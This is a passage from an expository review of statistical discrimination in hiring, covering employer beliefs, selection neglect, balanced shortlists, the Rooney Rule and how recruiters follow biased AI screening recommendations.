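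Coate and Loury then require the employer to assign both groups to the demanding job at the same rate. In some cases this breaks the cycle, because training becomes worthwhile for workers in B. In others, the employer still expects less of B and lowers the standard to meet the requirement. Workers in B can then get the job without training, so many don't train, and the low expectation remains correct. Both outcomes are possible in theory, but Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, could reproduce only the first in the laboratory. Craig and Fryer (2017), in *Complementary Bias*, find that affirmative action is much less effective in their model, where workers must also guess whether a firm has made the investments that would allow them to thrive.

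Kannan and colleagues say these models concern the upstream effects of affirmative action, on the choices people make before they enter the pipeline. Their own model holds the types fixed and covers downstream effects, which could appear with the next class of graduates. The two approaches can lead to conflicting recommendations. A college that raised B's exam cutoff to make group membership irrelevant to employers would be relying on a difference between the groups that a fairer system might have reduced over time.

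Newer models make different assumptions about how employers and applicants behave. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) lets applicants spend effort on impressing the decision-maker, and finds that this can reverse the direction of discrimination. The reversal in the table of hiring costs comes instead from the employer's inference about a stricter exam.

*Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (2025) drops the assumption that employers know the true distribution of types. It studies two groups with equal skills and asks how much of the gap in average pay comes from employers' beliefs and how much from the quality of their information. In the two-stage worked example, if both groups had a mean of 0 but the employer believed that B's mean was −0.5, it would still set cutoffs of 1.65 and 2.15. The difference in treatment would look the same as rational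 statistical discrimination, but the employer would be turning away people from B who were worth hiring.

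## Do real employers decide as the rationality assumption requires?

Employers do use group membership as evidence about individuals, as the rational model assumes, but they often seem to exaggerate the differences between groups. They also adjust too little for how an earlier stage graded or filtered people, and they tend to follow an algorithm's recommendations even when these favour one group. Some of these mistakes add to the unfairness in the model, while others reverse its conclusions about how a college or screen should treat a disadvantaged group.

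### Using group membership as evidence

"Ban the box" laws in the United States bar employers from asking about criminal convictions on the application form, though employers may still check later. A rational employer who loses this information would rely more on anything else that predicts a conviction, including race.

*Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2018) tested this by sending about 15,000 fictitious online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the ban-the-box laws took effect. The applicants were young men with distinctively Black or white names, and some had a felony conviction. Before the laws, employers who asked about convictions were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without one. At these employers, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and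 43% more after.

An earlier draft, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), gives the callback rates at employers who had to remove the question:

| Applicant | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| White, no conviction | 13.8% | 15% |
| Black, no conviction | 12.7% | 11% |
| White, with a conviction | 8.8% | 15% |
| Black, with a conviction | 8.4% | 11% |

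Callbacks also rose by 1.3 percentage points at employers whose forms the laws didn't affect. If callbacks would have risen by the same amount everywhere without the laws, then the laws lowered callbacks for Black men without convictions by 3 points and raised them for white men with convictions by 4.9. Agan and Starr found that the racial gap at the unaffected employers shrank slightly, from 2.7 points to 2.2. The estimated effect of the laws on the gap is about 4 points, with p-values mostly around 0.04, so its exact size is uncertain.

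Fixed prejudice can't easily explain the loss for Black men without convictions, because an employer who rejects all Black applicants would also have rejected them before the law took effect. More likely, employers used race in place of the missing information. The experiment measured only callbacks for entry-level jobs, mostly at chains, so it doesn't show who was eventually hired.

This result supports the model's premise that employers treat people with the same record differently by group. It also weakens the case for withholding information as a remedy. In the model, withholding grades works only after a very strict exam, and these applicants had not passed one.

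#### Evidence from wages

Employers learn more about people after hiring them, which allows another test. Suppose a worker's productivity is a × s + z, where s is schooling and z is ability that employers can't see at first. People with more schooling tend to have more of this ability, so its expected value is b × s. If the employer has learned a share θ of what there is to know about z, the worker's wage is

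w = [a + (1 − θ)b] × s + θz.

As θ rises from 0 to 1, the return to schooling falls from a + b to a, and the return to hidden ability rises from 0 to 1.

In *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, Altonji and Pierret (2001) looked for this pattern in survey data on young American men. The survey included fathers' education, siblings' wages and the AFQT, an aptitude test whose scores employers generally don't see. As the men gained experience, their wages depended less on schooling and more on these hidden indicators of ability. Employers therefore seem to judge new workers by their education and revise that judgement later.

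Altonji and Pierret found little evidence that employers use race in the same way when setting wages. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that the results are inconsistent with firms making full use of the information in race (Altonji and Pierret, 1997). This evidence weakens the model's impossibility results, which assume an employer who uses group membership whenever it is informative. As the previous section showed, an employer who ignores group membership can satisfy equal opportunity with a single exam cutoff.

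Both studies can be right, because wage data cover only people who already have a job, and unequal pay between colleagues is probably easier to notice than a missing callback. The callback experiment is the closer match for a hiring pipeline.

### Are employers' beliefs accurate?

An employer can use group membership as evidence and still be wrong about the groups. Agan and Starr checked for such errors using a national survey of men aged 18 to 25 without a college degree, in which 29.4% of Black men and 24.7% of white men had a conviction.

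By a rough calculation, this should have made little difference. Suppose an employer who can't see convictions calls people back at the average of the two earlier rates, weighted by the actual share of each group with a conviction. The callback rate would be 11.4% for Black applicants and 12.6% for white applicants, so white applicants would get about 10% more callbacks. They actually got 43% more. Once the general rise in callbacks is subtracted, employers behaved as if about 70% of the Black applicants and 2% of the white applicants had a conviction.

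Those implied beliefs are sensitive to small changes in the callback rates, but a later draft supports the same conclusion. According to NELP's *Ban-the-Box “Statistical Discrimination” Studies Draw the Wrong Conclusions*, Agan and Starr found that employers acted as if more than half of young Black applicants had a felony conviction. NELP, a US workers' advocacy group, argues that illegal discrimination by employers is to blame and that ban-the-box laws do help people with records.

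Employers also neglected the difference between a high-school diploma and a GED, a substitute for one, though it predicts convictions much better than race does. In the same survey, 43% of young men with a GED had a conviction by age 25, compared with 18% of those with a diploma. Agan and Starr varied the credential on the applications, and employers gave it no significant weight, even after they lost access to criminal records. An employer interested only in predicting convictions would have paid more attention to the credential than to race.

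If employers exaggerate the difference between groups, this strengthens the model's conclusion that a group-blind exam does not produce equal treatment. In the earlier example, the groups' average types differ by 0.5, and a student of type 1.5 in group B has a 24% chance of a job. If the employer believes the difference is 1, it requires a grade of 2.65 from group B instead of 2.15, and the student's chance falls to 12%.

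#### Telling mistakes from prejudice

Such mistakes can look exactly like prejudice, so it is hard to tell how common they are. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) represents this with an isodiscrimination curve, the set of combinations of beliefs and preferences that lead to the same unequal treatment.

Take the earlier case in which both groups have an average type of 0 but the employer requires a grade of 1.65 from A and 2.15 from B. Any of these employers would do so:

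| What the employer believes B's average type to be | Extra value it demands from B because of prejudice |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.21 |

Sending out matched applications reveals the difference in treatment but not which of these employers is responsible. Data on later performance don't settle this either, because in all three cases a graduate who only just gets hired has an expected type of 1.21 if from B and 1.00 if from A. A researcher who assumes that employers' beliefs are correct would conclude that the employer is prejudiced. But in the first case the employer only has mistaken beliefs, and accurate information would end the discrimination.

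The opposite error, mistaking prejudice for accurate statistical discrimination, is also possible. If B's average really is −0.5, a prejudiced employer who wrongly thinks the groups are equal would choose the same grade cutoffs as an unprejudiced employer who knows the true average.

Bohren, Haggag and colleagues reviewed research on discrimination published in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018. About 62% of the papers discussed whether prejudice or statistical reasoning was the cause, but only 6.7% considered inaccurate beliefs in their analysis. Much of what past studies attributed to prejudice may therefore be partly due to mistaken beliefs.

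They also studied the problem in a hiring experiment. Some participants answered a set of questions as workers. Others, acting as employers, saw 20 worker profiles with details such as country of origin, gender and age, and stated the highest wage they would pay each worker. Employers earned more if the workers they hired had answered more questions correctly. The experiment confirmed that researchers who ignore inaccurate beliefs will mistake them for prejudice.

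Researchers can separate the causes by asking employers what they believe, or by giving them accurate information and seeing whether their decisions change. If employers keep a false belief after learning the facts, they may have a motive for holding it. Showing employers several signals of the same kind about a candidate can also isolate prejudice, because beliefs about the group matter less as employers learn more about the individual.

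Because of the selective labels problem, experience won't necessarily correct a false belief that keeps a group out.

### Allowing for earlier stages

A rational employer with accurate beliefs about the groups must still work out what a grade or a place on the shortlist means, given how the earlier stage worked. The closest evidence comes from *Inflated Applicants* (Swift, Moore and colleagues, 2013), which studied whether professionals adjust for lenient grading.

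In their first study, 23 admissions staff at a selective US university assessed nine fictitious applicants to an MBA program. The instructions said that the applicants' colleges were similar in quality and selectivity. Each file gave the applicant's grade average and the average at their college, so the staff could subtract one from the other.

| Applicant's grades | Strict college, average 2.4 | Middle college, average 3.0 | Lenient college, average 3.6 |
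|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below the college average | 0% admitted | 4% | 30% |
| At the average | 9% | 57% | 91% |
| 0.3 above the average | 26% | 87% | 96% |

An above-average student at a strict college had a slightly lower chance of admission than a below-average student at a lenient one. The college's leniency should have had no effect, but per grade point it affected the chance of admission about half as much as the student's own performance relative to classmates.

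Executives made a smaller error of the same kind. Swift and colleagues asked 129 of them to rate airport managers for promotion, based on the share of flights that left on time. Some managers ran airports where 85% of flights had historically left on time, and others ran airports where 70% had. In the executives' ratings, a percentage point that came from the airport's historical advantage counted about a seventh as much as one that came from the manager's own effect.

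Participants might have suspected that lenient colleges or punctual airports were better in some way the instructions didn't mention. A third study removed this possibility. Online participants saw ten earlier guesses by each contestant in a game of guessing people's weights, then bet on contestants. An earlier guess counted as correct if it was within 30 pounds for three randomly chosen contestants, but within 4 pounds for the other three. The participants knew the grading rules and that contestants had been assigned to them at random, and they could see the actual guesses, yet 81% of the contestants they chose came from the leniently graded half.

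Participants thus chose the strictly graded contestants at about 0.23 times the rate of the others. Their chosen contestants still did almost as well in the next round as the three who had been most accurate in the first, averaging 3.56 correct guesses out of 10 compared with 3.67. A mistake can therefore be very unfair to candidates while making too little difference to the employer to be noticed.

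Real admissions records give less clear evidence. Swift and colleagues analyzed decisions at four selective MBA programs, using average grades from 198 colleges. Among applicants who performed equally well relative to their classmates, those from colleges with higher average grades did better. But the effect was not statistically significant in two of the seven models. Better colleges also tend to give higher grades, so part of the effect may reflect differences in college quality that the available measures miss.

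These studies suggest that a manager in a hiring pipeline may not fully correct a biased score, even when the manager knows how much the score was lowered and only has to add that amount back.

#### What happens if the employer ignores selection

A related mistake is selection neglect, which means treating the people one sees as if nobody had filtered them. An employer that completely neglected selection would judge each graduate only by grade and group, ignoring the college's decision to admit them. In the running example, its estimate of a graduate's type would be (μ + g)/2, where μ is the group's average type and g is the grade. It would require a grade of 2.0 from group A and 2.5 from group B, whatever exam cutoff the college used.

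The effect of the exam cutoff for B is then the opposite of what the rational model predicts. The table shows the chance of a job for a student of type 1.5 in group B:

| Exam cutoff for B | Rational employer | Employer who ignores selection |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 21% | 16% |
| 0 | 24% | 15% |
| 1.01 | 30% | 11% |

If an employer ignores the fact that the exam selects students, a stricter exam doesn't raise the employer's estimate of graduates, so it only makes a job harder to get. A high exam cutoff without grades fails completely, because this employer would value every graduate at the group's average and hire nobody.

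Selection neglect also removes the compensation that a rational employer gives to victims of a biased exam. Suppose groups A and B have equal types, but the exam marks B down by 0.5. If the employer is rational, a student of type 1.5 has a 41% chance of a job if they belong to A and 44% if they belong to B. If the employer ignores selection, the chances are 29% and 26%.

Real employers probably fall between these extremes. The professionals in the grading studies made some allowance for leniency, though not enough. The affirmative action experiment in the previous section also suggests that employers sometimes draw conclusions from an earlier selection policy. A college or vendor therefore can't assume that a stricter screen will make employers think better of those who pass.

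#### When screening changes who applies

Employers face a harder inference if the screen also affects who applies. *The Gatekeeper Effect* (Koren, 2023) models a candidate who is either a good or poor match for a job and has only a rough idea which. If the candidate applies, a gatekeeper with its own imperfect information decides whether to let them take a test. The test imposes a burden γ on the candidate, in time and preparation, but only if the gatekeeper lets them through.

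Good matches always pass the test and value the job at 1. Poor matches pass with probability φ and value the job at α. If a share μ of candidates are good matches and the gatekeeper is right with probability q, a candidate applies when

p/(1 − p) ≥ [(γ − αφ)/(1 − γ)] × [(1 − μ)/μ] × [(1 − q)/q],

where p is the chance of being a good match according to the candidate's private information.

Suppose half of all candidates are good matches, γ is 0.5 and αφ is 0.1. Without a gatekeeper, people apply if they see at least a 44% chance that they are a good match. With a gatekeeper that is right 80% of the time, they apply if they see at least a 17% chance, because the gatekeeper will probably reject poor matches before they have to take the test. The average applicant is therefore weaker. Koren proves that a sufficiently accurate gatekeeper still improves the final decisions, but an inaccurate one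 can make them worse.

If the gatekeeper judges one group less accurately, members of that group are more reluctant to apply. In the same example, a gatekeeper that is right only 65% of the time about group B would raise the group's threshold from 17% to 30%. Koren shows that this reluctance also arises when two candidates compete for one job, and that over time it can widen the gap in accuracy. When both candidates turn out equally suitable, favouring the one whom the gatekeeper judges less accurately can counteract this.

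The members of B who do apply are then more promising on average than they would otherwise be. A rational employer would account for this, but an employer unaware of it would underrate them. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues give a similar example of an employer who knows the true averages of two groups but doesn't know that stronger members of one group are more likely to apply. This employer discriminates by mistake, despite reasoning correctly from incomplete information.

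The admissions model leaves out this effect because everyone in it takes the exam. Koren's result is theoretical and depends on candidates understanding how the screen works, which few applicants facing an algorithmic screen do.

### Following an algorithm's advice

When an algorithm handles the earlier stage, the manager may see its recommendation alongside the résumé. A rational manager would weigh that recommendation according to its accuracy and correct for any known bias.

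Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how people use such advice in an online experiment with 528 participants and 1,526 hiring scenarios. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two white candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates had résumés of similar quality. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers excluded scenarios in which a participant chose that candidate. In the remaining scenarios, participants chose both candidates from one group and one from the other.

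The AI recommendations were simulated. Some favoured white candidates about as often as real language models did in the researchers' tests, and others reversed or exaggerated that bias.

| Recommendations | Participants choosing mostly white candidates, high-status jobs | The same, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Favour white candidates about three-quarters of the time | 75% | 70% |
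| Favour the other candidates about three-quarters of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Always favour white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Always favour the other candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants followed moderately biased advice so closely that their choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations. They resisted extreme bias only a little.

The forced choice affects how to read these percentages. Choosing mostly white candidates 75% of the time means picking 87.5% of the white candidates and 62.5% of the others, an impact ratio of 0.71. At 90%, the ratio is 0.58. These disparities are large, but smaller than the 75% and 90% figures might suggest. Advice also has unusual influence when the choice is between equally good résumés.

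For the same reason, following the advice wasn't necessarily irrational. Participants who saw no difference between the candidates lost nothing by accepting a recommendation, and nobody had told them it was biased. However, even participants who later called the recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to choose mostly white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI always favoured non-white candidates. A rational employer would not give so much weight to advice they considered bad.

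Experience with hiring and familiarity with AI did not help predict participants' choices. Taking a test of unconscious associations before choosing seemed to shift choices by about 13% against racial stereotypes, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that bias training works.

Online participants have less at stake than recruiters, but recruiters may not be much more resistant to AI advice. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI still tended to accept its feedback, even when its recommendations were inconsistent.

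Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether people amplify or reduce an algorithm's bias. Wilson and colleagues cite one of them, *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, in which people could choose whether to use a model's predictions when selecting candidates. Results may depend on how difficult the choice is and how the advice is presented, so people in some workplaces may not imitate an algorithm as closely as participants did in the newer experiment.

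If managers follow the screen this closely, the final employer does not correct for known bias as the model assumes, and the screen largely determines the outcome. But deference can help when the algorithm is less biased than the people using it. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a field study in which automated résumé screening reduced the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with recruiters' own screening.

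### When a language model makes the decision

An employer can also let a language model choose among candidates. To set the bias in their experiment, Wilson and colleagues had three language models rank résumés by how well they matched a job description, and selected the top 10%. The résumés signalled race through names and student or cultural associations. For high-status jobs, white candidates made up 83.5% of those selected when compared with Black candidates, 76.5% with Asian candidates and 61% with Hispanic candidates. For low-status jobs, the corresponding figures were 83%, 69.5% and 77%.

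These models convert texts into numbers and measure their similarity. They don't form beliefs about a candidate's value to the employer, so we have no reason to expect them to act like the rational employer. Chatbots that reason about each candidate, or newer models, might behave differently.

Language models can also pass on bias when one summarizes résumés and another chooses from the summaries. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) links unstable hiring decisions to summaries whose evaluative wording varies with the candidate's name. A model that judged every summary by the same standard could still treat equally qualified candidates differently, much as the managers did with biased recommendation letters.

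Tests that change only a name or a group affiliation can reveal direct discrimination, but they don't show whether a language model takes an earlier screening stage into account. One could test this by giving the model the same shortlist with different descriptions of the screen, such as one saying that the screen marked down one group. A rational employer would change its choices in a predictable direction. Without such tests, an employer has little basis for assuming that a language model will correct for a biased screen.

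### The case for keeping the assumption

The rational employer is still useful as a benchmark. For example, the 43% racial gap in callbacks in the ban-the-box data is evidence of exaggerated beliefs only because we can calculate that accurate beliefs would produce a gap of about 10%.

The benchmark also shows which problems would remain if employers made no mistakes. Teaching employers the true averages of two groups would remove the discrimination caused by false beliefs. But if the averages really differ, a rational employer would still require higher grades from one group.

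A policy that relies on employers' mistakes may also stop working once they learn. Lowering the exam cutoff for B slightly helps the type 1.5 student as long as employers ignore selection, but it hurts that student once they understand the policy. The rationality assumption has no obvious replacement, since the mistakes go in different directions. The employers in the callback experiment gave race too much weight and the GED too little.

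Another common argument is that competition will eventually drive out irrational employers. This argument is weaker here, because a very unfair choice reduced participants' correct answers in the guessing game by only about 3%.

The safest policies work whether or not employers are rational. More accurate measurement does well by this standard. Averaging four grades helps the type 1.5 student in group B when the employer is rational, and it also raises that student's chance of a job from 15% to 56% when the employer ignores selection.

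## Does a balanced shortlist lead to balanced hiring?

A balanced shortlist usually leads to more balanced hiring, but seldom to equal numbers of hires, even if the manager treats everyone alike. To shortlist more people from a group, the employer has to go further down that group's ranking, and a manager who uses the same criteria as the screen will tend to reject the added candidates. The policy works better if the manager uses different criteria from the screen, or if the screen was biased.

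### Policies that act on the shortlist

In 2003 the National Football League (NFL) in the United States began requiring teams hiring a head coach to interview at least one candidate from a racial minority. This requirement became known as the Rooney Rule, after Dan Rooney, the late owner of the Pittsburgh Steelers. Many law firms follow a similar policy, the Mansfield Rule, which requires at least 30% of the candidates they consider for leadership roles to come from underrepresented groups. Farajollahzadeh, Lee and colleagues report in *Why the Rooney Rule Fumbles* that 56% of S&P 500 companies had a policy of this kind for senior positions in 2023.

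An employer can also build the requirement into a screening algorithm. LinkedIn did something similar in 2018, when it changed its search tool to show recruiters a better balance of men and women. A stricter algorithm shortlists equal numbers of men and women, regardless of how many of each apply.

These policies leave the final choice to the manager partly because US employment law prohibits hiring quotas. But the manager may then have different aims from the people who draw up the shortlist. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2023), in *Hiring with Algorithmic Fairness Constraints*, describe how this happened at Facebook. From 2016, the company gave its recruiters one point for each candidate who got a job, and a bonus point if the hire added to diversity. The engineers and managers who made the final decision had no such incentive, and they turned down many candidates who would have earned the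 bonus point. Recruiters soon went back to their usual methods.

### When the manager agrees with the screen

In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis show that a balanced shortlist can lead to unbalanced hiring even when managers are unbiased. In their model, men and women have the same distribution of types, but fewer women apply. An algorithm scores all the applicants and shortlists equal numbers of men and women, which means using a lower cutoff for women. The manager then scores everyone on the shortlist herself and hires those above a cutoff that is the same for men and women. How balanced the hires are depends on the correlation between the algorithm's scores and the manager's.

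Suppose 700 men and 300 women apply, the algorithm shortlists the best 50 of each, and the manager hires 10 people. The lowest-ranked man on the shortlist is in the top 7% of male applicants, while the lowest-ranked woman is in the top 17% of female applicants.

If the manager's scores are identical to the algorithm's, she hires the ten people with the highest scores among all 1,000 applicants. On average, three of them are women. She would have hired the same ten people from an ordinary shortlist of the 100 highest-scoring applicants, so the policy changes who gets an interview but not who gets hired.

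If the two scores are unrelated, the shortlisted women's lower screening scores don't affect whom the manager hires. She is equally likely to hire anyone on the shortlist, and on average five of the ten are women. Bower and colleagues assumed the scores were unrelated in their example of minority interviewees, which is why a preference at the interview stage worked as well there as a preference at the hiring stage.

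Most employers fall somewhere in between. If the scores are normally distributed, the shortlisted men average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean on the algorithm's score, and the shortlisted women average 1.5. If the correlation between the algorithm's scores and the manager's is 0.5, half of this difference carries over to the manager's scores.

| Correlation between the two scores | Women among the 10 hires |
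|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 3.0 |

Women are 30% of the applicants, so hiring three women for every ten jobs already satisfies demographic parity over everyone who applied. Hiring five would make each woman who applied 2.3 times as likely as a man to get a job. Parasurama and Ipeirotis defend this more ambitious goal by citing studies in which women avoided applying for male-dominated jobs because they expected discrimination. Someone who judges fairness only by what happens after people apply could reasonably object to the goal.

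The policy can also make an unbiased manager look biased. With identical scores, she hires seven of the 50 men and three of the 50 women on the shortlist, an impact ratio of 0.43. An auditor who examined only her stage would probably suspect discrimination, but the gap comes from the different cutoffs at the screen.

A low correlation helps women only if it is low for both groups. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 for men but 0.3 for women, perhaps because the algorithm learned mostly from men's careers. The number of women hired then falls from 4.1 to about 3.1, because the algorithm is worse at predicting which women the manager will like than which men.

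#### Effects on quality

A screen whose scores differ from the manager's can also improve the quality of hires, because two accurate but different measurements contain more information than two that largely repeat each other. If each score has a correlation of 0.5 with type and the two scores are uncorrelated, the people hired in the example have an average type about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores also have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the average is about 1.5.

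An employer choosing between two equally accurate screening tools should therefore prefer the one that agrees less with its managers. But developers often train screening models on past decisions by recruiters or managers, because records of job performance are scarce. A model trained on managers' decisions is trained to match them as closely as possible, so a balanced shortlist has the least effect on who is hired.

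### The test on hiring records

Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated these correlations from the records of eight US technology companies, covering 799,108 applicants and 3,608 vacancies. The average vacancy had 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed the screen, seven passed the first interview and two received offers.

The records contain only decisions, not scores, so the researchers trained two language models on résumés and job descriptions. One predicted whether a recruiter would pass the applicant, and the other whether the applicant would get past the first interview. Because managers had judged only the people who passed the screen, the researchers compensated by giving more weight in training to interviewees who had been unlikely to pass it.

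The researchers treated the two predictions as the screen's score and the manager's score, and used the correlation between the scores to calculate the effect of a balanced shortlist. The last two columns of the table below cover vacancies with fewer female than male applicants.

| Type of job | Correlation between scores | Women among applicants | Women after the first interview, with a balanced shortlist |
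|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | 0.49 | 35% | 45% |
| Engineering and technical | 0.45 | 23% | 36% |
| Sales and marketing | 0.44 | 36% | 44% |
| Product and design | 0.44 | 33% | 43% |
| Customer service | 0.44 | 38% | 47% |
| Business development and operations | 0.41 | 38% | 45% |
| Human resources | 0.40 | 41% | 46% |
| Legal and public relations | 0.35 | 35% | 44% |
| All jobs | 0.43 | 31% | 41% |

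Overall, the policy closes about half of the gap between women's share of applicants and 50%. Parasurama and Ipeirotis suggest that correlations are higher in technical jobs because a résumé shows hard skills more clearly than soft ones. Higher correlations would make the policy less effective in the fields with the lowest share of women.

The table supports this explanation only partly. The policy closes two-thirds of the gap in finance, which has the highest correlation, but 60% in legal and public relations jobs, which have the lowest. Engineering ends up with the fewest women mainly because it starts with the fewest. A comparison of 254 individual vacancies gives clearer support. With a balanced shortlist, a higher correlation went with a lower share of women after the first interview, although the effect levelled off at a correlation of about 0.58.

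The researchers simulated these results using past data and didn't observe an employer introducing a balanced shortlist. They calculated the percentages in the last column by putting the estimated correlations into their model. They also assumed that selection after the first interview is unbiased, so that women's share stays the same until the offer.

The simulations may underestimate the policy's effect because both scores are predictions from the same résumé. A real manager also learns things at the interview that no résumé contains, so her judgement is probably less correlated with the screen than these estimates imply. But managers may react to the policy itself, for instance by doubting the women it adds to the shortlist. Laboratory studies also suggest that balanced shortlists do little in jobs that people strongly associate with one gender.

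#### A screen that complements the manager

Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose a different way to choose a balanced shortlist. Their complementary algorithm still picks equal numbers of men and women with high screening scores, but it also predicts how the manager will rate them and keeps the two groups' average predicted ratings as close as possible. The manager is then about as likely to choose the women on the list as the men.

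The researchers compared this algorithm with six others in simulations that allowed for biased managers and for differences between men and women. It produced the highest share of women among those hired. The average type, or quality, of the people hired fell only slightly, and it fell least when neither the screen nor the manager was very accurate. The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on diversity because the records contained no data on job performance, so the researchers had to generate types artificially.

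Requiring demographic parity at the screen, by contrast, slightly reduced the share of women hired. Recruiters at these companies had passed women at a higher rate than men, and parity removed that advantage.

The complementary algorithm can bring the two groups' ratings closer together either by finding women the manager will like or by leaving out men she would have liked. A man left out this way could fairly complain that he lost his interview because he was too well suited to the job. Managers may also resist the algorithm, since many expect a screening tool to reproduce their own judgement.

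### When scores are less informative about one group

Parasurama and Ipeirotis's model depends on women being a minority of applicants, but Farajollahzadeh and colleagues find that equal interviews can lead to unequal hiring even when the groups are the same size. The employer in their model is rational, knows how the groups differ, and learns each interviewee's type exactly. However, it can interview only a limited number of people and must choose them using a score it sees beforehand.

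An applicant's type is the sum of two independent parts,

t = a + e,

where a is the score and e is what only the interview reveals. Both parts are normally distributed with mean 0. Their variances are σ² and τ², and σ² + τ² is the same in both groups, so the groups have identical distributions of type. But σ² is larger in group A and τ² is larger in group B. The score is therefore more informative about people in A, and the interview is more informative about people in B.

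In their simulations, σ² is 6 and τ² is 4 in group A, and the values are reversed in B. With these values, if 1,000 people from each group apply for 20 jobs, the employer does the following:

| Interviews available | Policy | Interviewed, A and B | Hired, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | 33 and 27 | 12.5 and 7.5 |
| 60 | At least half from B | 30 and 30 | 11.9 and 8.1 |
| 200 | None | 83 and 117 | 10.7 and 9.3 |
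| 200 | At least half from B | 83 and 117 | 10.7 and 9.3 |
| 2,000 | None | 1,000 and 1,000 | 10 and 10 |

When the employer can interview only a few people, it prefers the safer candidates from A, whose scores are a good guide to their type. When it can interview more, it takes more chances on candidates from B, because interviews are more likely to reveal exceptional people in that group. In the second case, the policy has no effect because the employer already interviews more people from B than the policy requires, though it still hires fewer of them.

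The reason is that the best people in B are harder to spot before the interview. Suppose the employer interviews the 30 people with the highest scores in each group. Someone whose type is two standard deviations above the mean has a 30% chance of an interview in A but only 21% in B. The employer hires anyone that good if it interviews them, so the chances of being hired are also 30% and 21%, and the pipeline fails equal opportunity. Reserving somewhat more than half the interviews for B may not be enough either. In one of the researchers' simulations, B remained underrepresented among hires with 55% of the interviews.

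Under the policy, people in B who were just below the score cutoff get an interview, and people in A who were just above it lose theirs. The newcomers from B are less likely to clear the employer's bar than the people they replace, so the employer has to lower the bar to fill its 20 jobs. People with very high scores in both groups gain from the lower bar.

To support their assumption about scores, Farajollahzadeh and colleagues cite evidence that men's test scores are more spread out than women's, and that SAT scores are more informative for students from richer families. They have less reason to assume that interviews compensate by being more informative about the other group. They make this assumption so that the groups have equal distributions of type, and note that with equally informative interviews, group B would get fewer jobs even if the employer interviewed everyone.

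### Effects at other employers

Employers compete for the same candidates, and often only some employers adopt the policy. For example, at most 175 of the 264 large US law firms had Mansfield certification in 2023. Farajollahzadeh and colleagues therefore add a second firm to their model. Only the first firm adopts the policy, and every candidate prefers that firm. Each firm holds its own interviews, and a candidate can be worth more to one firm than to the other.

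The second firm doesn't want to waste interviews on people who will accept a job elsewhere, so it avoids the strongest candidates and concentrates on those the first firm passes over. The policy then has a knock-on effect:

1. The first firm starts interviewing some borderline candidates from B and stops interviewing some from A.
2. The second firm can now hire the borderline candidates from A without competition, but it may lose those from B to the first firm.
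3. The second firm therefore replaces some of its interviewees from B with people from A.

Farajollahzadeh and colleagues prove that the second firm hires fewer people from B when both firms have few jobs and can interview only as many people as they have jobs. In some of their simulations with more interviews than jobs, the second firm's loss was larger than the first firm's gain, so the two firms together hired fewer people from B.

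This can happen because the first firm has a higher hiring bar. Suppose ten borderline candidates from B each had a 40% chance of a job at the second firm, and now each have a 25% chance at the first firm instead. The expected number of them who get jobs falls from 4 to 2.5. The candidates from A who moved the other way have a better chance of being hired because the second firm's bar is lower. A candidate from B might still prefer the smaller chance if the first firm's job is much better, so a fall in hires from B doesn't necessarily make everyone in the group worse off.

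The result depends on the second firm being free to change its interview list. It is also a reason to judge such policies by hiring across a whole industry, because a firm looking only at its own figures would see an improvement.

### The NFL's record

Farajollahzadeh and colleagues cite two analyses of NFL hiring from 2015 to 2022. About one in three interviews was with a Black candidate, but teams hired Black candidates for 8 of 56 vacancies, or 14%. By these figures, interviews with Black candidates were about a third as likely to lead to a job as interviews with other candidates. Race was the most statistically significant difference between the candidates who got jobs and those who didn't.

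Unequal information alone probably can't explain such a large gap, because the corresponding ratio in the 60-interview example is about two-thirds under the balanced policy. Another possible cause is that teams hold interviews only to comply with the rule. Brian Flores, a Black former head coach of the Miami Dolphins, made this allegation in a 2022 lawsuit against the NFL and the New York Giants, claiming that the Giants had never seriously considered him for the job. The models leave out this kind of evasion because, in them, employers hire whichever interviewees turn out best.

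Black candidates got a large share of the NFL interviews but not a similar share of the jobs. The rule may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how many Black coaches the teams would have hired without it. Another study cited by Farajollahzadeh and colleagues found that Mansfield certification had no noticeable effect on diversity in law firms.

### When the screen is biased

*Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) reaches a more favourable conclusion, showing that requiring a finalist from an underrepresented group can raise both diversity and quality. In its model, a committee chooses a small number of finalists to interview. The committee judges majority candidates' potential correctly but divides every minority candidate's potential by a bias factor β > 1. If it would otherwise choose no minority candidates, the rule requires it to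 replace its lowest-ranked finalist with the best minority candidate.

The two groups have the same distribution of potential, which follows a power law:

P(potential ≥ t) = t^−(1 + δ), for t ≥ 1.

Under a power law, a few people are far better than everyone else, as with citations among scientists or sales among musicians. The smaller δ is, the more the best people stand out.

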